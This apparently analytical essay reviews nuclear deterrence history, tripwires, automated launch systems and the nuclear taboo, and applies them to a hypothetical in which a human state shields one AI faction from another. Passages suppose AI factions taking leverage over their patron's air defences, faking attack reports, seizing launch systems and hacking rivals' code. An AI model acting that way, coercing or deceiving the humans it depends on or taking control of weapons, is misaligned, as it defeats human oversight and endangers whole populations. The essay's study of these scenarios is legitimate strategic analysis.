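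Survey experiments give Schelling little support. *The Tripwire Effect* (Musgrave and Ward, 2023) tested whether the deaths of American troops make the American public demand war, and found little evidence that they do. *Trivial Tripwires?* (Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) surveyed European experts, who found forces with real military capability more reassuring than token ones. Neither experiment measures what an attacker would believe, and people may react less strongly to imaginary deaths in a survey than to real ones. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues instead that even a small force ties the patron's hands, because its loss provokes a nationalist reaction that can occur in any country.

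If tripwires work because of nationalism, the people at risk have to be P's own citizens. P could send citizens to work in A's data centres abroad, as engineers or guards. But their presence would do little to deter a cyberattack that left them unharmed, and B could warn them to leave before a physical attack. P might also remove them itself, since Reiter finds that governments tend to withdraw tripwire troops when they fear the troops will draw them into a war. B could learn a good deal about P's intentions if P evacuated A's data centres during a crisis.

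Shared military systems would be harder for B to avoid. If A ran the software for P's air defences or satellites on the same machines it used for its own purposes, B could not easily disable A without disabling part of P's armed forces. An attack on A would then be an attack on P, and P's threat would come much closer to direct deterrence. This is probably the best tripwire available to an AI faction, because B's most likely form of attack would trigger it.

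It would also give A power over its patron. A could switch off P's air defences if P tried to abandon it, and a fault in A's software could look like an attack by B. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* warns that, despite promises of human control, AI, command systems and nuclear weapons could still become entangled in several dangerous ways. P's leader would still decide whether to launch, but would do so after A's systems had failed and with A offering an explanation.

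P could instead follow Reiter and Poast's advice and send forces that would help A survive. For an AI faction these would include air defences around its data centres, spare power supplies and people who could restore its systems after a cyberattack. They would deter B by making an attack less likely to succeed, even if B was certain that P would never use a nuclear weapon. But the better they worked, the less A would need the nuclear threat.

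### Letting a machine decide

Treaties and tripwires can make backing down more damaging for P, but they still leave the decision to a person. P could go further and build a system that would launch automatically if B attacked A. Unless programmed otherwise, the system would launch even though the attack had already happened and a strike would leave P worse off. Carrying out the threat would then no longer depend on what P's leader wanted at the time.

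The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers would then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining Soviet missiles.

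Perimeter is weak evidence that states bind themselves in this way. People still had to launch the command rockets, which is why Reiter denies that Perimeter gave computers the power to start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, and Bruce Blair did not describe it publicly until 1993. A secret device can ensure retaliation but cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Perimeter also dealt only with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union itself, after which few people would have doubted the Soviet will to retaliate.

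Because there is so little history to go on, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) used the Estonian scenario to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. In the scenario, Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he would make the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected the NATO attack. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

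In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. Among them, 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported defying him.

The second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, since a real system might let a human override it. Automation still made the threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

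The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Putin when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving way to a machine.

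In the first study, automation also added 13 points to the public's perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, but it made no significant difference among MPs. Compared with the vague warning, explicit threats, whether automated or under Putin's control, made the public more hostile to Russia, more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the explicit threat did not significantly increase these reactions.

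Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident may help the state making the threat, because it raises the risk the target thinks it faces. The fear would help less against B, which might respond by trying to disable the launch system.

P would also have to prove that the system exists, which the experiments take for granted. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects they found "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that verification would be extremely difficult. A government would not show its enemy the source code, for fear of revealing a weakness. If automation makes threats more effective, governments also have a reason to lie about having it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a public announcement could help, because the leader's reputation would suffer if the claim proved false. Intelligence might also confirm the claim, and even partial belief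 could have some effect.

B might be able to verify the commitment more easily than a human government could. If B could break into P's networks, it might read the code and see that no human could stop the launch. This would be stronger proof than any government could offer another. But B might then also be able to change the code and disable the launch system, so that it no longer protected A.

### What automation would do to the bargain

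Automating the launch would make P's threat more credible, but P would give up the exclusive control that made its help valuable to A. A needed a patron because only humans could release nuclear weapons. If the launch were automated, an AI faction that gained control of the system could use the weapons without persuading any human. The system would be an obvious target for B, and A would have less reason to keep P's goodwill because it could try to take over the system itself.

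The system would also have to recognise an attack on A. Perimeter was designed to detect a nuclear explosion, which is hard to fake. B's attack might consist of a power failure or some deleted files, and the system would have to determine both that an attack had taken place and that B was responsible. Both factions would have the same reasons to deceive the system as to deceive P's leader. If P relied on A to report attacks, A could in effect set off the nuclear strike itself.

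Modern AI might handle such evidence better than a fixed set of rules, but it would have its own weaknesses. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that false data can fool machine-learning systems and that tampering with their training data can teach them the wrong lesson. Older rule-based systems are more predictable but perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. The paper concluded that machine learning was not yet mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved enormously since then, but in this scenario the systems that would try to deceive it have also improved.

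P might also have promised not to automate. Britain, France, the United States and China have all made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has not. Kimball points out that there is no way to hold governments to account, so these promises would not physically prevent automation. B would still have reason to doubt a sudden announcement that one of the four had given a machine control of its weapons. Russia could make the same announcement without contradicting itself, and the history of Perimeter would make it more plausible.

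A less drastic option would be to give launch authority to a military commander who seemed more likely than P's leader to use it. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated such authority in some circumstances. Delegation would keep the launch decision with humans alone, and it might make the threat more credible if the commander hated B or had people stationed at A's data centres. But the commander could still refuse after seeing what B had done and what harm a strike would cause, and B might be able to read the commander's messages as easily as the leader's.

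## What happened when states made nuclear threats for others?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each warned opponents several times that attacking a third party could lead to nuclear war. Betts (1987) studied these crises through declassified documents in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance*. He describes the American threats as vague and concludes that the presidents who made them were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared for the consequences if the threats failed. In most of the crises the threatened state held back, but historians often attribute this restraint to something other than the nuclear threat.

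### Indochina and the Taiwan Strait

In the spring of 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led army fighting French rule in Vietnam, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. France asked the United States for air strikes. A Pentagon study group concluded that three tactical atomic weapons would be enough to break the siege. The French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, later claimed that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had offered him two atomic bombs. Bidault said he refused because they would have harmed the garrison as much as its attackers. Dulles denied making the offer. President Eisenhower would not intervene at all without the support of Congress and the British, and the British refused. The garrison fell on 7 May.

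*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) leaves Dien Bien Phu off its list of nuclear threats because the United States neither threatened the Viet Minh nor demanded anything of them. Although the Viet Minh, like B, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, the United States let its ally France lose, partly because it would not act alone.

The United States did threaten nuclear use for an ally in a crisis that began later that year. In September 1954 Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy, an island that Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan still held just off the mainland. Washington signed a defence treaty with Chiang in December but left open whether it covered the offshore islands. In March 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In April the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai,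 offered to negotiate, and the shelling soon died down.

Dulles later claimed this as a success. But the historians Gordon Chang and He Di, who used Chinese sources, concluded in 1993 that Mao Zedong had not been planning to take Quemoy at the time. American pressure may also have encouraged China to build its own bomb. Mao decided to build one in January 1955, in the middle of the crisis, and historians count American nuclear threats among his reasons. B might likewise work harder on its own deterrent, such as the biological weapons that Shulman describes.

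China shelled Quemoy again in August 1958 and tried to cut off its supplies. The United States sent a large fleet, escorted Chiang's supply ships most of the way and delivered howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. According to Morton Halperin's once-secret study, American military chiefs expected to use nuclear weapons against Chinese bases if the fighting grew. Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons. On 6 September Zhou agreed to talks.

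Khrushchev then made a nuclear threat for his own ally, warning Eisenhower on 19 September that a nuclear attack on China would meet with nuclear retaliation. After the alliance had broken down, the Chinese government complained that he had spoken up only once he knew that there was no danger of nuclear war. A patron risks least when it makes a promise after the danger has passed, and A would notice the timing as easily as the Chinese government did.

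The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao shelled Quemoy largely to rouse the Chinese population for the Great Leap Forward, his programme of rapid industrialisation. Mao also came to prefer leaving the island under Chiang's control, because it tied Taiwan to the mainland. If so, the American nuclear threat guarded against an invasion that Mao did not intend. The supply convoys probably helped the garrison more than the threat did.

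### The Soviet letters over Suez

The Soviet Union made its most explicit nuclear threat for a protégé in 1956. Britain, France and Israel had attacked Egypt to reverse Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal and drive him from power. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British and French leaders demanding that they stop. He asked what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with modern weapons such as rockets. He made the same demand of Israel without the nuclear threat. Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire the next day.

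Khrushchev later said that the letters had forced Britain and France to stop fighting. According to Downes and Glaser, almost all scholars credit American economic pressure instead. Britain was running short of the reserves it needed to support the pound, and Washington would not help until the fighting ended. Soviet records confirm that Bulganin was bluffing. The Soviet Union could not yet hit Britain or France with nuclear weapons, and it had much less at stake than they did. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, does not seem to have worried much about the letter.

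P would have the weapons that Bulganin lacked, but it might also have the kind of economic power that Eisenhower used. As long as B depended on human power stations and chip factories, P could cut off B's electricity or spare parts at much less risk than launching a missile. That might protect A better than a nuclear threat would. Having that option would also give B a reason to doubt the nuclear threat, since Downes and Glaser argue that a target will question whether a state would use nuclear weapons if it could easily get what it wanted without them.

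### Berlin, 1958–61

Khrushchev next used nuclear pressure partly for East Germany, which was losing many people through West Berlin. In November 1958 he threatened to sign a treaty giving East Germany control of the routes into the city unless the United States, Britain and France withdrew their troops from it within six months. The Soviet Union tested more than twenty nuclear weapons that autumn and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany. Khrushchev renewed the demand in 1961 and carried out about fifty more tests.

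Khrushchev's spoken threats were more cautious than these preparations. He promised nuclear retaliation only if the West used nuclear weapons first. Downes and Glaser still count both episodes as nuclear coercion, because he was trying to make starting a nuclear war the West's only way to keep Berlin. He also threatened to reinforce his conventional forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025) quotes his warning to the American envoy John McCloy that he would answer one new American division in Germany with two of his own.

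B could put P in the position that Khrushchev wanted for the West. If B seized A's data centres without hurting anyone, P would have to choose between accepting the loss and using a nuclear weapon first.

The Western powers stayed in Berlin. They were patrons too, since they had promised to defend the West Berliners and kept a small garrison there as a tripwire. Khrushchev weakened his threat by extending deadlines, offering concessions and never signing the treaty. Downes and Glaser conclude that American officials gave it little credibility and stood firm both times. In August 1961 East Germany addressed its most urgent problem, emigration, by building the Berlin Wall, which stopped most people from leaving but did not require the West to give up anything it held.

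### The alert of October 1973

In October 1973 the United States used a nuclear alert to keep Soviet troops out of the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, asked both superpowers to send troops. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Richard Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone if the Americans refused. Henry Kissinger and other senior officials, meeting without Nixon, raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including nuclear ones. Sadat dropped his request, and the Soviet Union did not send troops.

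The alert protected Israel, but the Americans were also acting for themselves. Peter Rodman, an aide to Kissinger, recalled that they considered a Soviet intervention "absolutely impermissible" because it threatened a vital American interest. Schelling gave the same kind of reason for helping India in 1962.

The alert probably changed little. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the Soviet leaders had not intended to send troops. Nixon also sent Sadat a note asking him to consider what would happen to Egypt if two nuclear powers confronted each other there. One Soviet official later reported that Sadat dismissed the alert as "cheap blackmail". Sadat mainly wanted to save his army, and Downes and Glaser suggest that he could give up one way of doing so without losing much. Kissinger was meanwhile pressing Israel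 to let supplies through to the trapped soldiers. Likewise, B might be readier to comply with P if P also restrained A.

### Whose interests were at stake?

Downes and Glaser looked for every nuclear compellent threat since 1945, meaning a demand for change backed by a threat of nuclear use. They found ten and judged that three had succeeded. They do not sort the ten by whom the threat was meant to help, but five were at least partly for someone else: the Suez letters, the two Berlin threats, the 1973 note to Sadat, and a secret alert in October 1969 that Nixon hoped would make Moscow push North Vietnam towards a settlement. None of these five worked. Nixon kept the 1969 alert limited to hide it from the American public, which made it look like a bluff. He also failed to link it clearly to his demand, so the Soviets had to guess its purpose.

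In the three successes, the state making the threat was acting mainly for itself. The United States demanded Japan's surrender in 1945 after destroying Hiroshima, though historians still disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria each contributed to the surrender. In 1962 the United States made the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. In 1969 the Soviet Union brought China back to talks about their border, after an earlier threat had failed.

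Comparing five cases with five others cannot prove much, especially when the five failures were also among the vaguest or least serious threats. Cuba is also a partial exception. Khrushchev took an enormous risk by sending missiles there, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government, and he obtained Kennedy's public promise not to invade. He got it through a bargain in which he withdrew the missiles and Kennedy also agreed privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

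In August 1969, as part of the Soviet Union's successful threat to China, Soviet diplomats asked several governments, including the American one, how they would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities. The CIA director leaked this, and Chinese leaders began to fear an imminent attack. The private questions may have frightened them more than a public speech would have, because the questions looked like preparation for a strike. If P quietly asked other nuclear states how they would respond to a strike on B, and B was reading their messages, B might take the questions more seriously than any announcement.

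News organisations attributed 135 nuclear threats to Russian leaders between February 2022 and the end of 2024. According to the Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, most of these were frightening allusions or gestures, and Russia did not change the readiness of its nuclear forces. But at least once, in the autumn of 2022, there was evidence that Russian commanders were preparing for possible nuclear use. Because words alone can be hard to interpret, B would have good reason to watch P's forces more closely than its speeches.

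### How often does a threat protect an ally?

There have been too few nuclear crises to give a reliable success rate, so political scientists have also studied larger numbers of threats, most of which did not involve nuclear weapons. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to deter an attack on another. Deterrence tended to succeed when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Neither a formal alliance nor the overall strategic balance made a consistent difference.

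These results give P little reason to rely on a treaty or a large nuclear arsenal. They suggest that A would be safer if P traded heavily with it and had forces near its data centres. In his 1988 book on extended deterrence, Paul Huth also found that defenders did best when they matched the challenger's military moves without going much further, and combined firmness with some willingness to compromise. A nuclear threat against an opponent without nuclear weapons would go well beyond matching its moves.

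In their later data, Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises, or almost 60%. Lebow and Stein went through most of the same cases and accepted only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence, with at most two successes. They rejected some cases because they doubted that anyone had meant to attack, which left nothing to deter. For example, they denied that Germany had seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and thought that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff. Their most convincing success was the American effort to stop Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, but Huth and Russett objected that the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight.

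Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence meant but not on how to recognise an intention to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents or other historical evidence of what leaders intended. Huth and Russett replied that their critics had no consistent rules for judging such evidence and might be influenced by knowing how each crisis ended.

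Another difficulty is that crises often end in a deal, which can make it unclear whether deterrence succeeded. A patron may threaten war, for example, but also make its protégé surrender some territory. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* introduced a dataset covering 1895 to 1985 that treats compromise as a separate outcome. P might well protect A only partly, threatening B while pressing A to hand over some of its data centres. Both factions could then claim that the threat had worked or failed, depending on what they had expected.

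### The crises that never happened

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) offers a different explanation for the gap between the two counts. A deterrent threat is most successful when nobody challenges it, but then there is no crisis to count. The crises that do happen involve challengers who already knew about the patron's interests and went ahead anyway. Because of this selection effect, researchers who study only crises see the challengers that were hardest to deter.

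Suppose twenty possible challengers would each lose 160 in a nuclear war. Ten would gain 40 by defeating the protégé, so by the earlier formula they will accept a risk of war of up to 20%. The other ten would gain 640 and will accept up to 80%. If they all expect little from the patron and put the risk at 10%, all twenty will challenge it. The patron then makes a threat that raises their estimate to 30%. The ten with less to gain withdraw, so the threat has worked half the time.

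Now suppose the patron was more believable from the start, so all twenty put the risk at 30% before acting. The ten with little to gain never mount a challenge. The other ten do, and even a new threat that raises their estimate to 50% does not stop them. A researcher who counted only crises would find that this patron's threats always failed, even though its protégé faced half as many challenges.

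Fearon illustrates the point with two German decisions. In 1903, Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts and did not expect the United States to object. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated his fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany accepted arbitration, though historians still dispute whether he would have fought. In July 1914, by contrast, the German chancellor seems to have thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia. Russia's mobilisation convinced the Germans that it would, but they had already accepted that risk and did not stop.

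Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein kept the cases in which threats were most likely to fail, because they kept only those with strong evidence of serious intentions. In an earlier article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), he argued that when there are signs before a crisis that a defender cares strongly about its protégé, its threats during the crisis should be more likely to fail. He found support for his model in Huth and Russett's data. Downes and Glaser accept this selection effect but dispute its extent. They expect a roughly even contest rather than regular failure, because a defender that stays in such a crisis is also likely to be determined. Signorino and Tarar (2006) included both sides' strategic choices in their statistical model and found, contrary to Huth and Russett, that alliances and nuclear weapons did affect attackers' and defenders' decisions.

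Fuhrmann and Sechser's findings about defence pacts are less affected by this problem because they studied whether countries became targets at all, not only what happened in crises. But a promise made in peacetime is a poor guide to P's situation if A and B are already at war. If B attacked A knowing that P would probably object, it has shown that it will accept considerable risk, and another warning may add little. P's threat would be more likely to work if B had expected P to stay out.

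Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, separate threats that a target could foresee from those that surprise it. They expect the nuclear balance to matter more after a surprise, because the target did not consider it before entering the conflict. B has no nuclear weapons, so this would favour P. But Suez shows that surprise is not enough when the target thinks the patron is bluffing. A faction that planned carefully would also probably have considered P's intervention before it attacked.

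### Do nuclear weapons help a state make demands?

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons deter attacks but do not help states force others to change course. It uses a dataset of 210 compellent threats that states with and without nuclear weapons made between 1918 and 2001. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that nuclear states got their way in 20% of their attempts and other states in 32%. Nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons.

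Kroenig (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion using a different dataset of international crisis outcomes. He found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win. He reasons that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one. In the earlier calculation, its D would be smaller and its ceiling higher.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85% of the crises in the dataset Kroenig uses contain no coercive threat. The dataset records an American victory over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964, because American aircraft carried Belgian troops to rescue hostages while Moscow complained. It also does not separate victories won by threats from those won by fighting. For example, the United States drove Iraq out of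 Kuwait by force in 1991, after its threat had failed.

Kroenig replies that almost nothing predicts success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and that some of their results would mean weak states are better at coercion than strong ones. He suspects a problem with how they coded the cases. He also accuses them of ignoring Schelling's argument that states can threaten to raise the risk of war without promising to start one. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that leaders could make such threats but seldom do, because they prefer to stay in control.

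A lower success rate does not necessarily mean less power. If a strong state demands a province, a weak one demands a village, and each succeeds half the time, the strong state gets much more. States also choose whether to build nuclear weapons. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of the 2017 book, noted that ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to build them, which could distort any comparison with states without them.

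We can't learn much about explicit nuclear threats from either dataset, because they are rare in both. Downes and Glaser found that only 12% of nuclear states' compellent threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data included a nuclear threat, as did 17% of Kroenig's cases. Some nuclear coercion might also go unrecorded, if a weak state gave way before anyone threatened it. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened often, because a concession large enough to be worth a nuclear threat would be easy to notice, and the weaker state could usually wait to see whether the threat came.

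### Protecting what A has and recovering what it lost

In all these cases the protégé was a government with territory, so everyone could see whether it still held Quemoy or West Berlin. The target had cities to lose and a leader who could receive a letter and order a halt. Eden could stop the advance at Suez within a day of deciding to. By contrast, A might suffer a serious attack that P could not see, and B might have no single member with the authority to call it off.

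The difference between deterrence and compellence is more likely to carry over, because it depends less on who the target is. In Berlin the Western powers needed only to stay where they were, while Khrushchev had to make them leave. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* cites Schelling's explanation that a state demanding a change has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. A state defending the existing situation can wait and leave the opponent to decide whether to start a war.

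Until B attacked, P's threat would be a deterrent, like the American promise to West Berlin. Once the attack was under way, P would be trying to make B stop, as Bulganin tried to make Britain and France stop. B would then have to abandon a campaign it had already put resources into, and its human partners would see it give way. Recovering data centres that B had captured would be harder still, since P could destroy them with a warhead but could not use one to retake them for A.

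B might move through these stages faster than P's leader could respond. A cyberattack could erase A's systems in minutes and leave nothing for B to return. P could then punish B, or threaten to strike if B attacked whatever remained of A. That threat would again be a deterrent, but it would protect a smaller A, and B would have just seen P fail to act.

A truce could also restore the advantage of defending the status quo, if both factions accepted the new line between them. But they could soon dispute that line. After the 1973 ceasefire began, Israel went on to surround an Egyptian army, and within two days the superpowers were threatening each other over where the fighting should have stopped. P would need to know which data centres each faction held when the truce began, and might have only the factions' own records to rely on.

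## Would the nuclear taboo hold leaders back?

None of the crises after 1945 ended in a nuclear strike, even though several of the threatened states, like B, had no nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain why the United States never used the bomb against North Vietnam, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using it. Nina Tannenwald (1999) argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* that a norm against nuclear weapons had developed and made leaders less likely to use them, even when nobody could retaliate in kind. If she is right, P's leader might refuse to strike B however much P stood to lose from A's defeat.

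### How the taboo works

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, rather than the fact that states have not used them. It applies to first use, which P's strike would be. She counts any launch other than a test as use, so the taboo would cover the strike even if the warhead exploded in space.

At its weakest, the taboo is one more reason against a strike, since even a leader who feels no moral objection may still expect outrage from allies and voters. But it can also limit which options a leader considers. People come to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional ones and to think that civilised countries do not use them. A leader who shares that view would not weigh A's value against the consequences of a strike, because they would never consider a strike an option.

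Tannenwald suggests that the taboo, by drawing so much attention to nuclear weapons, also shields other weapons from criticism. P could bomb B's data centres with conventional missiles, perhaps killing as many people, and face far less outrage than for a nuclear strike. P's leader could therefore keep part of the promise to A without breaking the taboo, and B could expect the leader to do that.

To show that the taboo has an effect of its own, Tannenwald looked at how American officials discussed nuclear use. She found that they talked about a prohibition as well as targets, stockpiles and escalation, which she would not expect if only practical concerns mattered. Even officials who resented the prohibition believed it limited them. She also found that the burden of justification had shifted. In 1945 the few officials with doubts about the bomb had to justify them, and Henry Stimson, the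 secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. By the 1991 Gulf War, anyone who wanted to use a nuclear weapon would have had to justify using it.

The change had begun by the Korean War. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that an atomic strike would affect world opinion very differently from a conventional strike with the same military results. When Harry Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, did not think the bomb was a fundamentally new kind of weapon, but still found it "offensive to all morality".

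Some of Truman's advisers also considered bombing a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, flew over it and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which left only a small scar. He reported that only nuclear weapons would destroy the dam, but the United States did not use them. The dam is a closer parallel to a data centre than a city is, because it was infrastructure that a nuclear weapon would have destroyed more reliably than conventional bombs could. But we can't credit the taboo alone for the dam's survival, because Truman also had practical reasons to limit the war.

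### A tradition, or just bad weapons?

"Taboo" may be too strong a word for the reluctance to use nuclear weapons. People do not usually discuss breaking a taboo, but nuclear states write detailed plans for nuclear war. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), by Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin, describes how Kennedy's advisers gave him a plan in the 1961 Berlin crisis with four phases of escalation, the last involving general nuclear war.

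T. V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, proposed a restraint weaker than a taboo. He argued that leaders held back because they understood how terrible the effects of a nuclear attack would be and expected one to ruin the attacker's reputation, and that this repeated restraint became a tradition. A leader can still break with a tradition after deciding that a protégé is worth the damage.

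The reputational loss Paul describes can be added to the earlier calculation. When P stood to lose 30 if A fell and 100 in a nuclear war, its limit was 30% and B's was 20%. If damage to P's reputation added another 200 to its loss from a war, the total would be 300 and P's limit would fall to 10%, so P would have to back down first. The prospect of this damage could therefore defeat the threat even if nobody in P's government thought a strike was immoral.

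Leaders may also have decided against nuclear weapons because they would have been of little use. In Korea, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that they had too few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe and that Korea offered few good targets. They also feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald replies that such reasons are not always independent of the taboo, since a government that expects never to use a weapon will not prepare to use it. Goddard and Larkin criticise the division between rational and moral explanations. But if conventional missiles could destroy B's data centres, P's leader would not need a taboo to decide against nuclear ones.

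Whatever its source, the norm could collapse. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo* compares it with the norm against bombing cities from the air, which did not survive the Second World War, and concludes that non-use is much more fragile than most analysts think. In Tannenwald's account of 1945, years of firebombing had already worn down the rules protecting civilians by the time the atomic bomb was ready. A long, deadly war between AI factions could wear down the nuclear taboo in the same way, so P's threat might be more believable late in such a war than at its start.

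### What people say in surveys

Historians of the taboo mostly study leaders who decided not to use nuclear weapons. Since about 2010, political scientists have also asked the public what they would want done in an imaginary crisis, changing one detail at a time to see which details affect the answers.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that the United States could attack an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria with either conventional or nuclear missiles, with the same expected civilian deaths. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness. Those who still objected seemed to fear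 mostly that a nuclear strike would set a precedent and encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested a much bloodier choice, modelled on Truman's in 1945. According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 read an invented news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

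About 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. In both cases, just over 59% said they would support a president who had ordered the strike, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. So some people who would not have chosen a strike would still support a leader who did. In another version, where the war could end in a settlement that left Ayatollah Khamenei as a spiritual leader, more than 40% still chose to kill 100,000 Iranians. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* interprets this as a sign of a desire for vengeance.

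Americans are not unusual in this. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable support in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for nuclear strikes that offered a military advantage.

Critics doubt how much these answers mean. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out real political stakes. Their own experiment used statements Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that no military advisers gave an opinion in the Iran scenario, whereas foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real strike as soon as a government seriously considered it.

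Other researchers found that small changes to the questions lowered support. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment, they reminded people of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians, and fewer people supported bombing the city. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar result by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear blast.

In a real crisis, people would hear arguments from both sides. Sagan and Valentino tested this in 2025 by giving Americans reasons for and against a strike together. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. Moral and legal arguments had little effect, but the warning about setting a precedent still reduced support after people had read the other side. That agrees with the 2013 result, and it suggests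 that P's opponents at home would do better to ask which state might use a nuclear weapon next than to say the strike was wrong.

### Support for using nuclear weapons to protect an ally

In the Iran experiment, a nuclear strike would spare the lives of the respondents' own soldiers. P's voters would not be sparing their own soldiers by saving A, so studies about allies are a better guide.

David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko (2022) surveyed Americans, Japanese and South Koreans about a crisis with North Korea. They found little support for US nuclear strikes, either as a first use or in response to a nuclear attack. North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons and B could not, so people might be less cautious about striking B. But Americans had far stronger reasons to defend Japan and South Korea than P's voters would have to defend A.

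People are less troubled by another country's nuclear strike than governments might expect. Joshua Schwartz (2024) asked Americans and Indians about nuclear attacks by different countries on targets such as Iran or a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory. Support was no lower when an ally or partner launched the strike than when the respondents' own country did. It ranged from 37% to 54%, though none of the targets had nuclear weapons, as he wrote in Lawfare. Citizens of P's allies might therefore tolerate a strike on B that their governments condemned.

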